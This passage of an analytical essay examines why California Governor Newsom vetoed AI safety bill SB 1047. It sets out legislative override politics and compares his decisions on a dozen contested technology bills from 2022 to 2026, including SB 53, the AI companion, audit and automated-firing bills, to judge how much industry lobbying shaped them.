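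Newsom ran almost no risk of being overruled. In March 1980, when the legislature had just overruled Brown four times, the Los Angeles Times wrote that his veto was about as awesome to legislators "as a popgun". A governor in that position may sign a bill he dislikes because another defeat would make him look weak. Not having that worry made a veto easier for Newsom, but it did not give him a reason to veto SB 1047, since he had the same freedom with every bill on his desk and signed most of them.

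The custom may have had more influence on Newsom's silence over the summer than on the veto itself. Steve Boilard, a political analyst at Sacramento State, compared overrides to nuclear deterrence in an interview with Adler. He said the legislature does not have to use the power often, as long as the governor thinks it "might occasionally" do so. A governor who feared an override would have had good reason to send Wiener his objections while the bill could still be amended, so that they could compromise and avoid a fight. Newsom could wait until the text was final and then reject it. Still, even in a bolder legislature, the threat would have been weak for SB 1047 because the bill had only 48 votes in the Assembly.

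Legislators also knew that a yes vote might never have any consequences. If Kousser is right about their motives, some of the 78 who voted for SB 1047 may have been less committed to it than their votes suggest. The final debates lasted only 15 minutes on the Assembly floor and two in the Senate, according to CalMatters' Digital Democracy database, although two Assembly committees had earlier spent a combined 97 minutes on the bill. Legislatures rush through many bills in the last week of a session, so the short debates are only weak evidence of indifference.

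The 1994 Senate vote is more revealing. No senator had voted against the deportation bill when it first passed, but 12 of the 15 Republicans who voted on the override sided with Wilson, the governor from their own party. They may have sincerely supported the bill but cared more about backing their governor, or they may have voted for it only because it was popular. Either way, far fewer senators were willing to insist on the bill against his wishes than the first vote suggested. If four of the 30 senators who voted for SB 1047 had likewise sided with Newsom, an override would have failed in the Senate too.

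But voting yes on SB 1047 must have carried some political risk, or more members would have done it. Sixteen Assembly members voted no and 15 did not vote, even though the bill had the support of union leaders and celebrities whom Democrats like to please. Members also couldn't be sure in August that Newsom would veto the bill, since forecasters put the odds at roughly even. The vote totals are good evidence that most legislators were willing to let the bill become law, but much weaker evidence of how many would have fought Newsom for it.

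### Trying again the next year

On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another of Wiener's bills. SB 966 would have required licences for pharmacy benefit managers, the intermediaries between insurers and drug manufacturers that negotiate prices and process claims. It had passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2, well above the thresholds for an override. Newsom wrote that he did not think licensing would address rising drug costs and that the state needed more data first.

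Susan Bonilla, who led the California Pharmacists Association and had served in the Assembly, wanted the legislature to override Newsom. She told CalMatters that the state had already completed a study in 2020 and that the bill included its recommendations. She said that passing the bill again would waste legislators' time and that patients could not wait.

Wiener called Newsom's decision "a really, deeply bad veto" but did not ask for an override. He said the legislature should be willing to override vetoes "from time to time" on important issues, and complained that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen". He was already thinking about reintroducing the bill.

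The legislature would almost certainly not have overridden the veto of SB 1047 even if the bill had received six more Assembly votes, which would have given it the 54 needed for an override. The closest test is SB 966, which had the same author and was vetoed on the same weekend, so its supporters faced the same leaders and the same deadline. SB 966 had 16 more Assembly votes than an override required, and no prominent Democrat had campaigned against it the way Pelosi had against SB 1047. The legislature still didn't attempt to override that veto.

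Wiener reintroduced the drug bill in 2025 as SB 41. During the session, Newsom's administration told him that it would put the licensing requirement in legislation accompanying the state budget instead. Newsom signed SB 41 on 11 October 2025, just over a year after vetoing its predecessor. Reintroducing the bill had worked, though the new text suited the governor better.

Other legislators do the same. In 2026 they sent Newsom new versions of several proposals he had rejected (La, 2026, *Newsom shot down these proposals. They're back on his desk*). One would have let public colleges employ students without legal status, an idea he had rejected in 2024. Another, on how much water data centres use, was nearly identical to a bill he had vetoed the year before, but public opinion had since turned against data centres.

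Legislators resist a governor more readily when they can do it by not acting. In 2024, McGuire at first refused to convene the Senate for a special session that Newsom wanted on petrol prices. Two years later, Newsom pressed for major changes to utilities' liability for wildfires in the last weeks of the session. The negotiated version left out many of his priorities and then died in the Assembly. Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026) called this a surprising defeat for him. Blocking a governor's proposal takes a majority in one house, or a leader who won't schedule it, whereas an override takes two-thirds of both houses.

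A legislator who wants a new law doesn't have that option and has to write a bill the governor will sign. Wiener did this with AI too, introducing the narrower SB 53 in 2025.

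## Did Newsom treat other technology bills the same way?

Newsom signed some technology bills that the industry opposed and vetoed others. Between 2022 and 2026 he signed several laws to protect children online, over the objections of associations that represent Google and Meta. He also vetoed bills on driverless trucks, children's chatbots and automated firing that technology companies or other employers opposed. By the time he signed a major AI law, at least one large developer or industry group usually supported it.

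If industry pressure decided SB 1047, it should also have affected Newsom's decisions on similar bills. The table covers twelve contested cases, two of which each combine a pair of related bills. One of the most frequent opponents is TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon.

| Year | Bill | What it did or would have done | Industry's position | Who pressed for it | Result |
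|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Children's online privacy law | Make online services protect children's privacy | NetChoice sued to block it | Child-safety groups | Signed |
| 2023 and 2024 | Two driverless-truck bills | Require a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles | TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2024 bill | Teamsters union | Both vetoed |
| 2024 | SB 976 | Limit "addictive feeds" and notifications for minors | NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed | Child-safety groups | Signed |
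| 2024 | News payments bill | Make Google and Meta pay news outlets | Google agreed to a cheaper settlement | News publishers and journalists' unions | Shelved |
| 2025 | SB 53 | Make large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Anthropic backed it; TechNet and the California Chamber opposed | AI safety and youth groups | Signed |
| 2025 | SB 243 | Require disclosures and suicide protocols for AI companions | Several trade groups backed the amended bill | Its author, after many child-safety groups withdrew | Signed |
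| 2025 | AB 1064 | Keep potentially harmful AI companions from children | Trade groups opposed | Child-safety groups | Vetoed |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Restrict automated employment decisions | Business groups opposed | State labour federation | Vetoed |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | Set standards for AI audits and register auditors | OpenAI and Anthropic backed them; software trade groups opposed | AI safety groups | Both signed |
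| 2026 | SB 1119 | Require child-safety measures for AI companions | OpenAI backed it | Parents and legislators | Signed |
| 2026 | AB 1709 | Keep "addictive" social media features from under-16s | Trade groups opposed | Child-safety groups | Signed |
| 2026 | SB 947 | Require a human check on automated firing and discipline | Business groups had opposed the 2025 version | State labour federation | Signed |

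### Children, trucks and news

NetChoice sued to challenge the 2022 privacy law, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. The Los Angeles Times reported that the lawsuit angered Newsom, who has four children, and that he complained directly to technology executives. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, he signed SB 976, which restricted notifications to children's phones at night and during school hours. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill on behalf of members such as Google and Meta.

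Newsom was willing to defy Google and Meta on some issues. The children's laws are weaker evidence about his relations with the investors who led the opposition to SB 1047, because Ron Conway and Andreessen Horowitz probably cared much more about AI developers' liability than about when Instagram could send notifications to teenagers.

The truck bills are a closer parallel, because they set a new industry against a large and organised group of supporters. In 2023 the Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, backed a bill requiring a human operator in any autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Newsom vetoed it. The union tried again in 2024 and he vetoed that bill too, in a message released the day before the SB 1047 veto. He said he had offered several amendments that the bill's supporters had not accepted. State regulators had drafted rules that could allow companies to test driverless trucks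 on highways. The Teamsters said such a system would benefit only "a handful of billionaires in the tech industry".

Newsom never had to decide on the bill to make Google and Meta pay for news, because legislators shelved it in favour of a settlement. Google and the state agreed to spend $250 million over five years on local journalism and AI research, a fraction of what the bill might have cost the companies. Newspaper publishers supported the deal, but journalists' unions, which had no part in the negotiations, opposed it. Newsom was a party to the deal and committed public money to it, so he helped Google avoid a more expensive law.

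Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* lists four other bills he vetoed in September 2024, including the second truck bill. Another, co-sponsored by the state's privacy agency, would have made browsers offer users a setting to opt out of the sale of their data on every website. A third would have required consent before companies sold or shared children's data, and the fourth would have made operators of driverless vehicles report collisions. TechNet opposed all four, as well as SB 1047.

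Consumer Watchdog's list of five vetoes that TechNet wanted gives only a partial picture of how Newsom treated the industry, because it excludes bills he signed. One of these was SB 976, which the industry had also fought. In 2025, Newsom also signed AB 566, which was similar to a browser bill he had vetoed.

### Why SB 53 was easier to sign

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, in which Scott Wiener had left out much of what companies disliked about SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney.

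An earlier version of SB 53 kept SB 1047's annual independent audit, but the version Newsom signed did not. The auditor would have checked whether a developer was following its own safety protocol, then sent the results to the Attorney General (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026).

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it had never endorsed SB 1047. The company still preferred federal rules but said that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) reported that no other major AI company publicly supported SB 53. OpenAI did not endorse it, according to Fortune (2025), though the United States Studies Centre described OpenAI's position as soft support. Meta called the law "a positive step" after Newsom signed it.

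The business associations had changed their minds less. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group all opposed SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Chamber and the Leadership Group had also asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Their opposition was not enough to stop an AI safety law, at least when the bill was milder and the largest developers were no longer fighting it hard.

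Newsom also faced less opposition from his own party over SB 53. The Hill reported that it was better received than SB 1047, which several prominent California Democrats in Congress had criticised. More than 20 technology and youth safety groups asked him to sign SB 53. Wiener, who had complained about the lack of early input on SB 1047, this time thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Because Newsom had helped shape SB 53, his signature doesn't show whether he would have accepted a stricter bill from Wiener over the developers' objections.

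Republicans in Washington were also trying to block state AI laws altogether. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a provision to do this to his party's budget package, but it met resistance from both parties and was removed, according to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’*. The Trump administration still wanted a pause on state laws when Newsom signed SB 53, and Trump later ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over AI rules it considered too burdensome.

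This federal threat probably made SB 53 easier to sign. Companies that hoped Congress would override state laws had less reason to spend heavily against a mild California bill. The threat also gave California Democrats a new reason to defend their state's AI laws. But it does not explain all of Newsom's decisions that autumn, because two weeks after signing SB 53 he vetoed a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots.

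### The fight over AI companions

On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243, a bill on AI companions, which are chatbots that can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. Hours later he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on the same subject. Parents had sued companies after their children talked to chatbots about suicide and then killed themselves.

AB 1064, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is artificial if users might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbots from telling minors to engage in sexual conduct.

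Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* that industry groups at first opposed both SB 243 and AB 1064. Several of them came to support SB 243 as the alternative after Padilla weakened it by removing independent audits and exempting products such as video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics then withdrew their support for SB 243. Common Sense and dozens of other groups asked Newsom to sign AB 1064.

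The industry groups spent more on lobbying. In the first half of 2025, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the American Innovators Network together reported spending a little under $500,000 on state lobbying. Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California, the two advocacy groups Lima-Strong counted, reported about $95,500. All six groups also worked on other bills, and the figures end before the busiest weeks of the session.

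The American Innovators Network was a new coalition led by Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors that had campaigned against SB 1047. In three months it spent over $50,000 on more than 90 Facebook and Instagram ads about California politics. In over two dozen of them, it claimed that AB 1064 would "hurt classrooms" by taking useful tools away from students and teachers. The network asked Newsom to veto both companion bills, but he vetoed only one.

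Two people briefed on the discussions told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on recent amendments to SB 243, and Padilla said the office had worked "very collaboratively". Newsom was therefore probably ready to sign that bill before the last appeals reached him, so a last-minute phone call is unlikely to explain his choice between the bills. The industry may still have influenced the amendments.

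AB 1064 also had an unusual advantage. Newsom's wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had appeared with Bauer-Kahan at an event supporting online safety measures for children, where she called regulation "essential". Bauer-Kahan said she was optimistic because the governor was "first and foremost a dad". Newsom vetoed the bill despite this advantage and the pressure from children's groups.

TechNet and the California Chamber opposed both SB 53 and AB 1064, so their opposition can't explain why Newsom signed one and vetoed the other. AB 1064 would have kept companies from offering some products to children, while SB 53 mainly made companies disclose their practices. Newsom could also veto AB 1064 and still show parents a milder law on children's chatbots, much as he could point to his other AI laws after vetoing SB 1047.

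### Audits, firing and children's safety in 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a system for independent AI audits. SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting audits under state AI laws. Neither law requires developers to be audited, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

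Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic endorsed the bills in August and that OpenAI announced its support only hours before Newsom signed them. OpenAI's announcement came too late to have had much influence, unless the company had told Newsom's office earlier. Anthropic had more time to exert influence, but the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*), so the bill hardly depended on one company's support.

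The trade associations again disagreed with the developers. TechNet opposed SB 813, and the California Chamber opposed it unless the author made further changes. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance objected to both bills because they would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing. In an earlier letter about AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other groups had complained that AI auditing lacked proper standards and professional oversight. The complaint was fair, but the main purpose of the two bills was to create those standards and oversight.

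By then, Anthropic and OpenAI both supported an Illinois bill requiring large developers to hire outside auditors every year. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of powerful models and for government power to block dangerous ones. The companies therefore had little reason to fear the voluntary audits in SB 813, and their support for the bill was not a major concession to Newsom.

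Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing auditors inside leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". Critics had attacked SB 1047 for requiring something similar, but the order did not impose either measure on companies.

Newsom also signed a law against automated firing on 30 September 2026, having vetoed a broader version the year before. The 2025 bill, SB 7, would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. It passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 17 and the Senate by 28 to 9, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of retailers, grocers and local business groups that opposed it, partly because it treated independent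 contractors like employees. The state labour federation wanted Newsom to sign it.

Newsom vetoed SB 7, which would have regulated the use of AI in employment decisions, on the same day as AB 1064. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he agreed employers could misuse such software, but called the bill's restrictions "overly broad" and objected to making companies give notice before using even harmless tools. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, promised to work with Newsom's office on another one.

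McNerney's new version, SB 947, applies only to firing and discipline. If an employer relies mainly on software for such a decision, a person must confirm it using other evidence or the information behind the software's output. The law excludes independent contractors and requires notice only after a decision, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. McNerney had therefore met one of Newsom's main objections and one of the Chamber's. Lorena Gonzalez of the labour federation still praised the law as an example for other states.

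Newsom was tougher on companies when children's safety was involved. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which requires companies offering companion chatbots to children to assess the risks and limit use to two hours a day by default. It also requires independent child-safety audits, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1064 he had vetoed eleven months earlier, co-wrote the bill. OpenAI supported it, even though it was much stricter than SB 243.

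On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to remove features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. Trade groups opposed the bill, and Meta criticised its restrictions on personalised feeds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wanted a veto because it thought the bill would in effect ban social media for under-16s (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

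AB 1709 is good evidence that Newsom did not always do what large technology companies wanted, but defying Meta was easier than it had been in 2022. In August Meta had settled a lawsuit with California and other states by agreeing to let teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed without personalised recommendations. AB 1709 goes further than the settlement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

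### The industry's new political committees

By 2026 the industry was also spending heavily on elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Meta planned to put $20 million into a California political committee and another $45 million into a committee for state races more generally. Technology interests, including Google and Meta, had spent tens of millions of dollars on California races by late October, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). An opinion article in CalMatters, *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California’s Legislature* (2026), accused wealthy donors of trying to "handpick the Legislature".

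Leading the Future, a committee working mainly on congressional races, raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants one set of national AI rules to replace state laws. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported that the committee backed Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, in his June primary. Obernolte supported some AI rules, and had co-written a draft federal bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors twice a year.

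Anthropic has funded the other side, giving half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by September 2026, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. A politician who supports AI regulation can therefore now expect help from part of the industry, whereas supporters of SB 1047 had nothing comparable to offer in 2024.

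These committees are too new to explain the veto of SB 1047. They could not threaten Newsom directly in 2026 either, because he was not on the ballot, though he might have worried about their role in a presidential race. Legislators had more to fear, yet they passed AB 1709 and SB 813 a couple of months before the election. Meta's spending evidently didn't deter most of them from restricting social media. The spending may have more effect on the legislature elected in November, which will send its bills to a new governor.

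### Did industry support cause the signatures?

Newsom's record on AI could look like obedience to the industry even if companies had no influence on him. If a governor ignored companies and signed any bill he thought imposed a modest burden, companies would still support or tolerate most of the bills he signed and fight most of the ones he vetoed, because they also prefer modest burdens. Their positions would then predict his decisions very well without causing them.

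Two kinds of decision would help to separate the explanations. Signing a strict AI bill that the large developers all opposed would show that Newsom did not need their consent, while vetoing a light AI bill that they opposed would suggest that he did. No AI bill in the table is a clear example of either. AB 1709 is strict and he signed it over industry opposition, but it regulates social media. The 2024 bill on children's data is closer to the second kind, because legislators had weakened it before he vetoed it, but it wasn't mainly about AI either.

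Industry support also doesn't always mean that a bill is mild. OpenAI backed SB 1119 in 2026 even though the bill contained audits that legislators had removed from SB 243 the year before. By then, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, had sued OpenAI, and the company had developed a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. So it had more reason to accept rules it could already largely meet, and to be seen supporting them. Lawsuits and public anger could have pushed Newsom and OpenAI in the same direction without either following the other.

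The comparison may also understate the industry's influence, since companies can weaken a bill before it reaches the governor. Legislators removed independent audit requirements from SB 53, SB 243 and AB 1064 before Newsom received them. By July 2026 they had not enacted an AI audit requirement "despite numerous attempts", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it. If industry lobbying got the audits removed from SB 53, it had succeeded before Newsom signed the bill.

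Legislators also amend bills because they expect a veto. Padilla and Wiener negotiated with Newsom's office, and McNerney rewrote his employment bill after a veto. Supporters of the truck bills refused the changes Newsom offered, and he vetoed the second bill as he had the first. His vetoes therefore partly reflect which legislators were able and willing to compromise with him, as well as which companies objected.

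Twelve cases are too few to settle the question, especially since many are in the table because they were contested, and conditions changed a great deal between 2022 and 2026. Still, it seems unlikely that trade associations could simply order a veto, since Newsom signed SB 976, SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1709 over their objections. It seems more likely that he avoided imposing strict rules on AI developers until some of the largest were prepared to accept them.
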